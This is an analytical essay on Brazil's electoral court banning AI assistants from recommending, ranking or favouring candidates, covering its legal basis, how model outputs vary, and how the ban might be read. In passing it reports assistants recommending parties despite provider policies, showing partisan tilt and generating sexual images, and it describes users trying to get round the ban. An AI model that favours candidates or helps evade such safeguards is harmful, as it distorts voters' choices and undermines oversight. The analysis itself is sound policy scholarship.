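# Election commissions and electoral courts as regulators of AI assistants

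## Election authorities, AI assistants and the meaning of "de facto regulator"

On 2 March 2026, the seven judges of Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) voted unanimously to ban AI providers from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a user asks. The ban is part of the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), a set of rules on election advertising, and covers general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. No Brazilian statute makes the TSE a regulator of AI, which raises the question of how far an election authority can become one in practice.

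An AI assistant here is a conversational system that runs on a large language model and answers questions on any subject. Its provider is the company that offers it to the public. Voters bring political questions to these systems. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, cite an estimate that up to 13 per cent of eligible voters used conversational AI during the 2024 general election in the United Kingdom.

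### Who runs elections, and what they can order

"Electoral management body" is the usual term for an institution with legal responsibility for one or more of these tasks: deciding who may vote, accepting candidates' nominations, running the polling stations, counting the votes and adding up the totals. The definition comes from *Electoral Management Design* (2014), a handbook from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. It excludes courts that only settle election disputes, as well as the US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law but does not run elections.

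International IDEA sorted 217 countries and territories by who runs their elections. In 63 per cent of them it was an institution independent of the government, usually a commission, as in India, Canada and South Africa. Such a commission manages its own budget and typically answers to the legislature, the judiciary or the head of state. In 23 per cent the government ran elections through a ministry or local authorities, as in Denmark, Singapore and the United States. Another 12 per cent, including France, Japan and Senegal, had a mixed model, in which a government department organises the vote and an independent body supervises it. The remainder held no national elections. These figures are from 2014, and some countries will have changed models since. The distinction still matters for AI, because a government department that runs elections generally has power only to implement rules that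 another body writes.

International IDEA classes electoral courts that run elections under the independent model, but they are an unusual form of it. In Costa Rica and Uruguay, the electoral body writes regulations, conducts the vote and judges disputes, and no other branch of government can review its decisions. Brazil has also had judges run its elections since 1932. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, the election lawyer Fernando Neisser says this was because, after decades of fraud, reformers distrusted a legislature with a direct interest in the results. Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, organises elections as well as judging them, so it counts as an electoral management body.

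The powers of these bodies vary as much as their form. Most can make binding rules. International IDEA's 2014 list of those bound by such rules includes voters, parties and candidates, the media, and election observers, but not software companies. A body that wants to write rules for an AI provider therefore has to find a legal basis first. Its rules must be consistent with the constitution and the election laws, and courts can usually review them.

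A second power is to order the removal of content, which is useful because it is fast. Neisser told Courthouse News that Brazil's electoral courts can take down in an hour or two what an ordinary court might need a month to remove. But removal requires content that stays at an address, such as a post or a video, and an answer in a private conversation with an assistant does not.

Some bodies can also judge cases or punish offenders, though these powers vary widely. The commissions of Liberia, Mexico and Portugal can impose fines, and Thailand's commission can indict people. Canada's can sign a compliance agreement with someone who has broken the election act or is about to, while Australia's refers suspected offences to the police.

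The last tool is non-binding advice, which an authority can publish even if it has no other power over an AI company. In August 2026 the TSE and the AGU, the office that represents Brazil's federal government in court, announced plans for a guide to AI in elections for public bodies, parties, candidates and platforms, according to O Dia's *Tribunal Eleitoral e AGU vão lançar guia para uso de IA* (2026).

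### How an assistant produces an answer

The language model at the core of an AI assistant generates text by predicting a likely continuation of whatever it receives, using patterns from its training data. It does not normally pick from a stock of approved answers. The model works in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Suppose, to simplify, that after a question about two candidates the model puts 90 per cent of the probability on words that open a refusal and 10 per cent on words that open a comparison. One person who asks will most likely get the refusal. If fifty people ask, the chance that at least one gets the comparison is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 per cent.

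Engineers can switch the random draw off so that the software always takes the most probable token, but the answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to server load. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. The order matters because computers round as they go. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0 instead of 0.1. A much smaller discrepancy can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software picks, and the answers diverge from that point.

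Larger causes also make answers vary. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. The answers drifted gradually and sometimes jumped. Some jumps matched updates the developers had announced, and others had no known explanation. In every model, answers also changed to some degree when the question included a remark such as "I am a Democrat". Those models are long out of date, but providers still update their systems and users still tell assistants about themselves.

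Providers try to steer their assistants' answers through further training and standing instructions. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT to "not express political preferences or recommend candidates even when asked explicitly". *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) quotes that policy and reports that the models tested would usually recommend a party when pressed. A provider can make a kind of answer rarer fairly easily, but eliminating it is harder, and an election authority that forbids it is asking for something close to elimination.

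### Four kinds of output

The simplest questions a voter can ask an assistant are factual ones about how to vote, such as where the polling station is or what to do after missing an election. A wrong answer can keep someone from voting, but there is little room to argue about whether it is wrong, because the right answer usually comes from the election authority. The TSE has its own assistant, ChatVote, which covers polling places, absences, biometric registration and the election calendar, according to Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026).

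Descriptions of candidates and parties leave more room for judgement. In May and June 2026, Peters and colleagues tested three models on party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They gave each model a passage explaining a party's stance on an issue and asked where the party stood. They then asked again with worse evidence, and scored the answers for accuracy, neutrality and honesty about uncertainty. On the German material, the average score was 97 per cent with clean evidence. It fell to 86 per cent when they removed the relevant passage, 85 per cent when they made it vague and 80 per cent when they added a passage that contradicted it. The models also toned down the parties' rhetoric. Real politicians are often vague and sometimes contradict themselves, so the lower scores probably better indicate how the models would perform in a real campaign.

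A voting recommendation is an answer that ranks, suggests or favours a candidate or party. The most direct request for one is "who should I vote for?", the central question in ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), a Brazilian study of how assistants respond to it. Voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, have matched users with parties for about two decades, generally by a published method. A typical one measures the gap between the user and each party on every issue, weights each gap by how much the user cares about that issue, and suggests the party with the smallest total. Atkinson and Saproza compared a formula of this type with Gemini 3 Flash, giving Gemini the views and priorities of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate. The two agreed for just under 70 per cent of the voters, but Gemini named the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula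 did. The cause of this tilt is very hard to trace, whereas anyone can check the formula.

The line between describing a candidate and recommending one is not always clear. Cen and colleagues asked models which candidate best fitted various adjectives, and the models most often chose Donald Trump for "corrupt" and "divisive" and Kamala Harris for "honorable". Such answers contain no voting advice, but it would be odd to call them neutral, and a regulator that bans recommendations has to decide how to treat them.

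The remaining kind is synthetic media, which here means images, audio or video that AI makes or alters at a user's request. The user might want a cartoon of a senator for a private joke, or a convincing fake of the senator taking a bribe.

Most people who write election rules on AI seem to have had one kind of synthetic media in mind, the deepfake published by a campaign. Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, certainly did in 2024, when its first rules on generative AI required advertisers to disclose any use of it in political advertising. A dispute from August 2026 shows the sort of case such rules fit. Grecchi (2026) reported in *Eleições 2026* that a federation led by the Workers' Party went to the TSE over a video with an avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro, which the rival Liberal Party had shown at its convention. Whatever the merits of the complaint, everyone saw the same video,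 and a party had chosen to show it. A court can watch the video, order a label or a removal, and hold the party responsible.

An assistant's answer to one voter has almost none of these features. Only that voter reads it, no campaign commissioned it, and the next person to ask may get a different answer. A "made with AI" label would give the reader no new information. Only the provider is in a position to act, and it can do so by changing the system's general behaviour. João Victor Archegas, a researcher at ITS Rio, told Courthouse News that this could require structural changes to the models, since it would be hard to make a separate version for the election period.

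Media made on request can fall under both kinds of rule, because a user may publish a file generated in a private conversation. The TSE's 2026 resolution forbids anyone to publish new synthetic content with a candidate's image or voice from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. It also forbids providers to generate sexual images of candidates at all.

### When an election authority counts as a regulator of AI

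Michelotti and Dourado (2026), in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, call the TSE "the de facto regulator of AI-related matters in Brazil", while noting that its jurisdiction ends with elections. The phrase is apt but loose. Any election authority that has fined a party over a fake video has, in some sense, regulated AI. Comparing countries takes something stricter, so an election authority counts here as a de facto regulator of AI assistants only if it meets four tests:

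1. Its rule binds the provider.
2. The rule concerns the assistant's output.
3. No general AI law assigns the task.
4. Disobedience has consequences for the provider.

Most rules on deepfakes do not make an election authority a regulator of AI assistants, because they do not bind the companies that provide them. Brazil's labelling duty, for instance, falls on whoever is responsible for the advertisement, not on a company such as OpenAI whose tools may have been used to make it.

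Output needs its own test because a rule or order can bind a technology company without changing what its assistant tells people. Meta owns an assistant and several social networks, and an order to delete a post from one of the networks does not affect the assistant's answers. The TSE resolution also requires companies that sell promotion for political content to give advertisers a field to declare that they used AI. This provision is about AI, but it does not change assistants' answers either.

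An election authority is a "de facto" regulator of AI assistants when there is no general AI law in which a legislature has chosen a supervisor for them. The authority can still cite a legal basis for acting. The TSE cites the Electoral Code and the Elections Law at the head of its resolution, though whether those laws extend to AI providers is a separate dispute. Brazil still had no general AI law in late November 2026, when *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (Leitão, 2026) reported that the bill was stuck in the lower house. The term would fit an election commission in the European Union less well because it would be working alongside general legislation. As Peters and colleagues point out, the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act already require assessments of AI applications that influence elections.

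Consequences means a fine, a suspension or another penalty that the authority, or a court acting on its rules, can actually impose on the provider. A guide fails this test however good it is. A formal ban can also fail it if nobody is able or willing to enforce it, and early evidence from Brazil gives some reason to check whether that is happening there. The MPF, the federal prosecution service, published a comparison of seven AI tools before and after the TSE's resolution. Six ranked candidates to some degree before the resolution, and all seven did afterwards. Ranking became more common overall, although some tools did less of it. The comparison cannot show whether the providers ignored the ban or tried to comply and failed, and a fine is a much better remedy for the first problem than for the second.

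## Where Brazil's electoral court gets its power over AI providers

When the TSE banned voting recommendations in March 2026, it relied on article 23, IX, of the Electoral Code and articles 57-J and 105 of the Elections Law. Congress wrote these provisions for other purposes, the oldest of them in 1965, and none mentions AI. The TSE's power over companies such as OpenAI and Google therefore depends on how broadly these provisions can be interpreted.

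### Three provisions and their limits

The Electoral Code, which the Presidência da República publishes as *Lei nº 4.737* (1965), dates from the early years of the military regime. Under Article 1, the TSE issues instructions for the code's "faithful execution". Article 23, IX, is broader and lets the court issue any instructions it deems appropriate for carrying out the code. Most of the TSE's rule-making relies on this power. It is a weak basis for an AI rule, though, because an instruction has to carry out something already in the code.

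Article 57-J, which Congress added to the Elections Law in 2017, is closer to the subject. That law is the main statute on campaigns, and the regional electoral court of Ceará (TRE-CE) publishes it with notes as *Lei n.º 9.504/1997 (Lei das Eleições)* (1997). Article 57-J requires the TSE to regulate articles 57-A to 57-I in line with "the technological tools existing at each electoral moment". Those nine articles, the core of Brazil's statute law on internet campaigning, set the date when online advertising may start, list the channels campaigns may use, and forbid paid advertising other than boosted posts, which a party or candidate pays a platform to show to more people. They also let courts suspend access to unlawful content for up to 24 hours. Congress evidently expected technology to change faster than the statute and wanted the TSE to keep the rules up to date, but those rules were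 about advertising.

Article 105 of the Elections Law lets the TSE issue all the instructions necessary to carry out the law. The court must first hear the parties' representatives in public, and it must publish the instructions by 5 March of the election year for them to apply to that year's vote. It must also keep to a regulatory role, "without restricting rights or establishing sanctions other than those provided in this Law".

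The TSE met the timetable in 2026, holding its public hearing on 4 February and adopting the resolution on 2 March, three days before the deadline. Several civil-society organisations had asked for rules on AI providers, according to *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by researchers at three of those organisations.

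The condition about rights and sanctions got less attention. Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution, ended his written vote by affirming that it strictly conformed to article 105, which he quoted as a duty to issue "all the instructions necessary" by 5 March. In the TSE's published text of the vote, an ellipsis replaces the statute's words about rights and sanctions. It also replaces the word "may", which turns a permission into a duty. Judges often shorten statutes when quoting them, and his point was mostly about timing, but the published decision does not discuss whether a ban on AI recommendations restricts anyone's rights.

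That question is harder to avoid with an AI company than with a candidate. Statutes already impose many duties on candidates, parties and broadcasters, so a resolution addressed to them can often fill in the details. For example, the same 2026 resolution sets the proportion of campaign leaflets that must be in Braille, and the TSE could point to a 2025 statute on Braille in campaign material. No comparable statutory duty mentions AI providers. If the resolution is the only source of the prohibition, it takes away a freedom that the companies had under the statutes, and Brazil's Constitution allows only a law to require or forbid conduct. The limit on sanctions causes a separate problem, because the TSE cannot create a fine for assistants and the ban itself sets no penalty.

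### How the power grew between 2019 and 2026

Most of the rules are in Resolution 23.610 of December 2019 on election advertising, which the TSE amends as elections approach. The 2019 text was lenient toward technology companies. Boselli and colleagues point out that it repeated the Elections Law's rule on boosted posts, under which a platform was liable only if it disobeyed a specific court order to take the post down.

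The TSE went much further on 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential runoff between Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Its Resolution 23.714 covered plainly false or badly distorted claims about the electoral process. Platforms had two hours to comply with a removal order, or one hour around polling day, and then faced a fine of R$100,000 to R$150,000 for every further hour. The TSE's president could extend an order to identical copies of the content. He could also suspend access to a platform that repeatedly disobeyed, for up to 24 hours at first, doubling each time after that.

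These powers only partly fit article 105. The suspension closely follows article 57-I of the Elections Law, which has the same 24-hour limit and the same doubling, although that article requires a request from a candidate or party. The hourly fines have no comparable basis in the Elections Law, whose usual fine for unlawful online advertising is R$5,000 to R$30,000, or double the amount spent if that is higher. The court also created these powers more than seven months after article 105's 5 March deadline.

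Brazil's Prosecutor-General immediately challenged the resolution in ADI 7261, a direct action asking the Supreme Federal Court, the country's constitutional court, to strike it down. He argued that the TSE had created prohibitions and penalties that only Congress could create, and that the result was censorship. The Supreme Federal Court refused within days to suspend the resolution and upheld it in December 2023. Justice Edson Fachin, who led the case, reasoned that the TSE had stayed within its rule-making authority and that judicial control of content after publication is not prior censorship. He added that in the short span of a campaign, false claims can crowd out everything else and keep voters from choosing freely.

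ADI 7261 is probably the TSE's best precedent, but it only partly supports the 2026 ban. The case was about false claims in posts that a judge could read before ordering their removal. The ban also covers truthful answers, and it applies before an answer has been written. An assistant breaks it by correctly telling a user which candidate's programme is closest to the user's views and suggesting a vote for that candidate, although nothing in the answer is false. Fachin's reasoning about disinformation does not help the TSE in such a case, but his reasoning about its competence does. So does the Court's tolerance of fines and a date that are hard to reconcile with the text of article 105.

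The TSE first added AI to its rules on 27 February 2024 with *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), which cites the same three provisions as its successor. The resolution required labels on synthetic media and banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown had agreed to them. The penalty for violating the deepfake ban was loss of candidacy or office. Campaigns could use chatbots to talk to voters if they disclosed it, but the chatbots could not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. The labelling and chatbot rules applied to campaigns, not to the companies behind the models.

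The 2024 resolution also gave platforms duties that applied without a court order. Platforms that carried political content had to assess in each election year how their services affected the integrity of the vote, and to act as soon as they detected or were notified of seriously false material about the electoral process. The TSE derived these duties from the platforms' "social function" and "duty of care", neither of which appears in the Elections Law's articles on the internet. Diario de Pernambuco's *Atacada pelos EUA, regra do TSE evita privilégio de candidatos por algoritmos* (2026) describes a rule from the same month that aims to stop large technology companies from using their algorithms to favour particular candidates. Concern about machine recommendations therefore predates the ban on assistants, though in 2024 it was about what platforms promoted.

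Resolution 23.755 of March 2026 extended that concern to AI systems that write recommendations themselves. In 2019, a company became liable for boosted posts when it disobeyed a court order. By 2024, some of its duties began when illegal content appeared, and in 2026 an AI provider's duty begins before any content exists.

### The argument for the power and its weak points

The TSE has not published a full argument for its authority over assistants. Nunes Marques's vote gives the ban's purpose, which is to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote, but a good purpose does not confer a power. Pieced together from the statutes and from judges' remarks, the argument would run as follows:

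1. Congress delegated the regulation of online election advertising to the TSE.
2. A voting recommendation from an assistant belongs to that subject.
3. Congress told the TSE to keep the rules in step with technology, so the court need not wait for a statute on AI.

Hardly anyone denies that the delegation exists, but its scope is disputed. On a narrow reading, the TSE may only work out the details of the law. On a wide reading, it may also fill gaps that Congress left, as long as it doesn't contradict the statutes. Article 105 favours the narrow reading, while ADI 7261 gives some support to the wide one. Even on the wide reading, the bar on restricting rights still applies, and an older case makes the TSE's position harder to defend on that point.

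The Elections Law once forbade radio and television stations to spread opinions for or against a candidate during the campaign. According to the notes in TRE-CE's edition, the Supreme Federal Court unanimously struck down that part of the law in June 2018, in ADI 4451. Broadcasters use public frequencies, which usually justifies stricter rules for them than for other companies, and their ban came from Congress. The TSE also forbids AI providers to offer opinions on candidates, but it does so through a resolution. If Congress could not impose such a ban on broadcasters, it is not obvious that the TSE can impose one on AI providers.

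The TSE has two decent replies. First, the 2018 ruling left in place a separate clause that forbids broadcasters from giving any candidate privileged treatment, so the Court evidently accepts some duty of neutrality during campaigns. Second, the ruling concerned the freedom of journalists and humorists, whereas a model's output need not be anyone's opinion, even its provider's. The second reply weakens the company's claim to a right of expression, but it has less bearing on the voter, who may have a right to ask for such an answer and read it.

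The hardest question is whether an assistant's recommendation counts as election advertising. Advertising ordinarily means something a campaign or its supporters put out to win votes, which hardly describes an assistant's private answer. The TSE nevertheless placed the ban in article 28 of its advertising resolution. That article implements article 57-B of the Elections Law, which lists the permitted channels for online campaigning.

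Article 57-B allows campaigning on social networks and similar applications if the content comes from candidates, parties or natural persons, and an AI company is none of these. Article 57-C forbids election advertising on companies' websites, even if it is unpaid. So if "vote for this candidate" counts as advertising when an assistant writes it on its provider's site, the statute already prohibited it before 2026, with a fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000. The TSE would then only have spelled out an existing prohibition, and article 105 would not prevent it from doing so.

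However, this depends on whether an assistant's answers count as advertising. Under the TSE's resolution, the advertising rules do not apply to messages that people send each other consensually in private or in closed groups. AI providers cannot use this exemption because it covers only natural persons, but it suggests that the TSE thinks of advertising as something addressed to a public. On the other hand, a provider whose assistant gives similar answers to millions of voters has the reach of a broadcaster, unlike a person sharing an opinion with friends.

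The TSE's legal basis for the ban is strongest for outright recommendations, which can plausibly be classified as advertising. The ban also covers rankings by criteria that the user chose and critical remarks about a candidate's record. These are harder to classify as advertising, so the legal basis for banning them is weaker.

The argument from changing technology has the most support from the judges. Justice Dias Toffoli told a seminar in the Dominican Republic in July 2026 that the delegation had allowed faster responses than the ordinary legislative process could, according to the TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026). The Constitution widens this difference in speed, because a law that alters the electoral process cannot apply to an election held within a year of its entry into force. For the October 2026 election, Congress would have had to pass any such law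 by October 2025, while the TSE could act until March 2026.

The objection is that Congress should still decide. Izabelle Paes Omena de Oliveira Lima, a member of the São Paulo bar association's electoral law committee, told Correio Braziliense (2025) that the TSE ought to update its resolutions for AI but could not create a "general legal framework" for the technology, which was a task for the legislature. Her distinction mostly supports the TSE, because a rule on answers about candidates is much narrower than a general framework. The one-year rule is harder to answer. It exists to prevent changes to election rules shortly before a vote, and a new prohibition seven months before the vote looks like such a change, even if a resolution is not formally a law. Urgency will also be a weaker excuse for the 2028 municipal elections, because Congress has until October 2027 to legislate for them.

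No known case challenges the ban itself. *Ministros do STF emitem decisões que alteram o cenário da disputa eleitoral* (Rechmann, 2026) includes the use of AI among the subjects on which Supreme Federal Court decisions influenced the 2026 campaign, but a decision about how someone used AI would not settle whether the ban is valid. One possible reason for the lack of challenges is that a foreign AI company cannot bring a direct action of unconstitutionality (ADI). The Constitution reserves that action for a short list that includes the Prosecutor-General, political parties with seats in Congress, the national bar association and national business associations, and the parties have little reason to defend an assistant's freedom to recommend their rivals.

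A provider could still dispute the rule as a defendant if someone brought a case against it. João Gabriel Archegas (2026) reports in *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* that a project following electoral court decisions has found novel interpretations of the new AI rules and difficulties in applying them. If the dispute reached the Supreme Federal Court, three of the eleven justices would also be members of the TSE, and the Court's settled case law does not disqualify justices for having taken part in a TSE decision. Three Supreme Court justices, Nunes Marques, Cármen Lúcia and André Mendonça, voted for the ban in March 2026. A challenger would therefore have better odds almost anywhere else, although these votes do not settle the outcome.

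### Why platform liability law does not settle the matter

Brazil's general internet statute, the Marco Civil da Internet of 2014, gave the TSE a convenient term for the companies it wanted to bind. The statute defines an internet application as a set of functions that people can use through a device connected to the internet. An online assistant easily fits that definition, so the TSE could address its ban to "application providers" that offer AI systems without inventing a new legal category. The Marco Civil's liability rules, however, deal with a different problem.

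Under article 19 of the Marco Civil as Congress wrote it, a company was generally liable for damage from a user's post only if it disobeyed a specific court order to remove the post. The TSE's 2024 resolution seemed to depart from this in article 9º-E, which makes platforms jointly liable if they do not immediately remove certain high-risk content during the election period, such as hate speech, serious falsehoods about the vote and unlabelled synthetic media. Costa, in *O uso da inteligência artificial na propaganda eleitoral brasileira*, argues that the two articles conflict. Boselli and colleagues are less sure, because article 9º-E does not specify whether "immediately" means after publication, after a complaint or after a court order. If it means after a court order, there would be no conflict.

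The Supreme Federal Court changed the general rule in June 2025, when it held article 19 partly unconstitutional for giving too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. A platform is now generally liable if it ignores a notice about unlawful content, even without a court order. Liability for offences against honour, such as defamation, still requires a court order. The Court presumes that a platform knew the content of the advertisements and boosted posts it promoted. Platforms must act on their own initiative against the gravest material, including content involving attempted coups and terrorism, and are liable for a systemic failure to do so.

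The ruling's new liability regime does not override the specific provisions of electoral legislation or the TSE's normative acts. Boselli and colleagues read this exception to mean that the TSE did not have to copy the new regime into its own rules. The exception also helps the TSE indirectly, because the Court named the TSE's resolutions alongside legislation as a source of special rules for internet companies. But the Court did not thereby approve whatever the TSE may put in its next resolution, and the whole ruling concerns what users post.

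The user writes the question, but the provider's own system writes the answer, so the provider is not merely hosting a third party's words. A provider facing a complaint about a voting recommendation could therefore hardly rely on what is left of article 19, or argue that it was entitled to notice first. For the same reason, the TSE cannot rely much on the 2025 ruling.

Some cases will involve both kinds of content. If a user posts a screenshot of an assistant's recommendation on a social network, the platform rules apply to the network because the screenshot is user content, while the ban applies to the company whose assistant wrote the recommendation. Grok can reply publicly to posts on X, and the same business owns both, so it would be odd for that business to treat Grok as just another user. A provider might also argue that the user is the real author, for instance when someone instructs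 an assistant to write as a supporter of a particular candidate. The ban leaves little room for that defence, since it applies even when the user asks. Neither the Marco Civil nor the 2025 ruling settles whether the defence would work in an ordinary claim for damages.

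## What Brazil forbids AI assistants to say about candidates

The ban takes up fewer than a hundred words of Portuguese. The TSE placed it in article 28 of its advertising resolution as § 1º-C, which forbids application providers that offer AI systems to do four things, even if the user asks:

1. rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns, parties, federations or coalitions
2. give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically in any form, directly or indirectly
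3. create or alter images or recordings that show a candidate in a scene of sex, nudity or pornography
4. write election advertising that amounts to political violence against women

### What each part covers

The ban applies to companies that provide AI systems. A voter who asks an assistant whom to vote for breaks no rule, and neither does a newspaper columnist who ranks the candidates. It is less clear how the ban applies to parties. Campaigns are allowed to use chatbots to talk to voters, and a party with a chatbot on its website is arguably a provider of an AI system. A literal reading of the ban would stop that chatbot from recommending the party's own candidate. The TSE is very unlikely to have meant this, so even the ban's opening words need some interpretation.

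Under § 1º-C, the user's consent is no defence, because the prohibition applies "even if requested by the user". This phrase matters because assistants mostly respond to requests. Without it, a provider could argue that a user who asked for a recommendation had chosen to receive one.

Item I forbids AI assistants to recommend, suggest, rank or prioritise candidates. Recommending or suggesting a candidate requires a judgement about who deserves a vote, but ranking or prioritising may not, since even an alphabetical list puts someone first. The item also covers parties, coalitions (alliances for one election) and federations (parties that commit to act as one for at least four years). It does not mention ideologies, so "Should I vote for the left or the right?" falls outside it, although item II probably covers that question.

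Item II is the broadest. Boselli and colleagues treat opinions, preferences and vote recommendations as examples of a single prohibition on favouring or disfavouring. This seems the better reading, because a separate ban on giving opinions would cover every subject, including films. On their reading, an assistant may say that last night's debate was dull as long as the remark gives no candidate an advantage.

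Item III targets sexual deepfakes, which people have used mainly to humiliate women in politics. Boselli and colleagues support a ban on producing them because removal and punishment come too late to undo the harm. They cite the early 2026 scandal in which Grok generated thousands of images of undressed women and children. The item covers images and recordings, so it doesn't apply to a sexual story in plain text. It has no exception for consent, whereas an order on compliance plans that the TSE (2026) published on 30 July requires safeguards only against sexual content without consent.

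Item IV relies on the concept of political violence against women, which Law 14.192 of 2021 defines as conduct meant to prevent, obstruct or restrict women's political rights. An advertisement claiming that a candidate is unfit for office because she is a woman would plausibly qualify, whereas a harsh attack on her tax policy would not. Item IV also suggests that the rest of the ban allows AI systems to write some election advertising, since there would otherwise be little point in forbidding this one kind.

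### How the ban entered the resolution

Justice Cármen Lúcia, then president of the TSE, warned in January 2026 that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the October vote, according to Telecomlive's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). The court held its public consultation on the election rules from 19 to 30 January.

The consultation made it hard to propose rules for assistants because its online form accepted comments only on provisions that the TSE had already proposed to add or change. IRIS (2026), an internet research institute in Belo Horizonte, called this a step backwards for public participation. Some contributors got around the restriction by using unrelated fields. The TSE's table of contributions includes, under a provision about parties' internal campaigns, a proposal to make providers of deepfake tools jointly liable unless they could show that they had acted diligently.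 The TSE rejected this proposal, which has the same wording as one of IRIS's.

IRIS also proposed requiring language model providers to show a link to the electoral courts' website when a model gave information about voting, and a link to a candidate's or party's official site when it gave information about them. Providers would also have to be transparent about the sources behind an answer. These rules would still have allowed an assistant to discuss candidates freely and even recommend one.

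Other submissions dealt more with synthetic media and campaign chatbots. Bioni, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Contribuição Data Privacy Brasil Minuta Propaganda Eleitoral*, proposed that campaign chatbots identify themselves clearly and let the voter end the conversation. In support, they cited a 2025 study by 22 media organisations that found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of assistants' answers. They also wanted providers of image, audio and video tools to guard against deepfakes, including sexual ones, and to have independent evaluators look for weaknesses. *Contribuições do Setorial Nacional de Ciência & Tecnologia e Tecnologia da Informação* (2026), from the technology group of the Workers' Party (PT), lists algorithmic manipulation and AI among the group's concerns.

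Boselli and colleagues welcome § 1º-C and name IRIS, Aláfia Lab, ARTIGO 19 and InternetLab among the groups that suggested it. But IRIS had asked for links and sources, and the TSE's ban went further than that. "Suggested" must therefore mean that the groups wanted specific duties for AI providers, not that they all wanted this ban.

It is unclear who wrote the stricter wording. Justice Nunes Marques, the rapporteur, counted 326 contributions on the advertising rules. In his vote he thanked the Electoral Prosecutor's Office and all his fellow judges for "valuable" input, but he did not report what prosecutors or companies had wanted for assistants. He did, however, single out three judges by name for credit on the compliance plans.

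He explained the ban in one sentence, saying it was meant to keep algorithms out of voters' decisions. He mentioned recommendations but not rankings, opinions or disfavouring, so his summary was much narrower than the text he was presenting. Elsewhere in the vote he praised campaigning in the "real world" as immune to algorithms, and denied that the new rules were meant to threaten anyone or dampen the contest.

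### Seven requests

That gap allows two readings. On a narrow reading, § 1º-C forbids an assistant to take sides, and the verbs in item I all describe ways of doing so, so an assistant may still state facts that help or hurt a candidate. On a broad reading, each term applies on its own, so any ordering of candidates is a ranking and any answer likely to move votes is indirect favouring. The table applies both readings to seven requests a voter or campaign worker might make.

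| Request | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the best candidate? | Describe the candidates without choosing one | Decline and link to the official list of candidates |
| Rank them by years in office | Give the ranking, with dates | Give each career separately, in no meaningful order |
| Who leads the polls? | Report the polls, with dates and margins of error | Link to the polls without naming a leader |
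| Which candidates support this policy? | Give every candidate's position | Link to every candidate's programme |
| Here are my priorities. Who fits? | Set out positions on each priority without naming a match | Decline |
| Write a speech for this candidate | Write it, on the same terms for all candidates | Decline |
| Is this accusation true? | Give the evidence and the status of any court case | Decline or link to official records |

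If a user asks who the best candidate is, neither reading of the rule lets the assistant name one, but what it may offer instead is less clear. If twelve people are running and the answer describes only the three best known, it has prioritised those three. An answer that covers all twelve avoids this, though many users will not read to the end.

A user might ask an assistant to rank the candidates by years in office. The broad reading, which would forbid this, fits the text better. The TSE wrote "rank" next to "recommend", so it presumably wanted to forbid more than recommendations, and the ban applies even when the user asks for the ranking. The narrow reading, which would allow it, fits the rule's purpose better, because sorting people by a public fact hardly interferes with anyone's decision. Who chose the criterion matters most. If a user asks only for the best candidate and the assistant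 replies with a ranking by years in office, the assistant has decided that experience is what counts, and the ranking has become a recommendation. Smaller choices matter too, since counting years as an appointed minister, for example, could move someone from fourth place to first.

It would be strange if an assistant could not repeat poll results, even though a poll ranks candidates. Newspapers publish polls every week of a campaign, and Brazilian law already requires pollsters to register them with the electoral courts. But an assistant can still favour a candidate in how it reports a poll. If one candidate has 41 per cent and another has 39, with a margin of error of two points either way, "the first candidate leads" and "the two are tied within the margin of error" are both defensible, but a campaign would care a great deal which one voters read. It is worse if an assistant cites one poll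 when three others show a different leader.

A complete answer to "Which candidates support this policy?" is a factual comparison. It becomes favouring if the assistant leaves out a candidate who supports the policy or counts a vague remark as support. Such errors are likely, since Peters and colleagues found that models describe parties' positions less accurately when the evidence is vague or contradictory. The safest approach is to include every candidate, quote what each has said about the policy and state which candidates have said nothing. On the broad reading of the rule, even this answer may be forbidden if the user has mentioned supporting the policy, because it then works as a list of suggested candidates.

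If a user lists their priorities and asks which candidate fits best, even the narrow reading forbids the assistant to name one, because that is a suggestion however carefully the assistant explains it. The assistant may put the candidates' positions next to each priority and leave the user to weigh them. But this comparison can have nearly the same effect as a suggestion. If one candidate agrees with the user on all five priorities and nobody else agrees on more than two, the user hardly needs the assistant to name a match.

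**Write a speech for this candidate.** A campaign speech is meant to favour its candidate, so the ban on "any form" of favouring seems to rule it out. But item IV and the field in which advertisers declare their use of AI would make little sense if AI systems could not write ordinary election advertising. The narrow reading is therefore stronger here, provided the assistant treats candidates alike. A provider whose assistant writes for one candidate and refuses another is favouring the first. A user can also try to get around the ban by asking for a speech "for whichever candidate deserves to win". The assistant then has to choose the candidate, so writing the speech amounts to recommending one. The TSE's July order requires providers to describe how they prevent and detect attempts to get around their safeguards.

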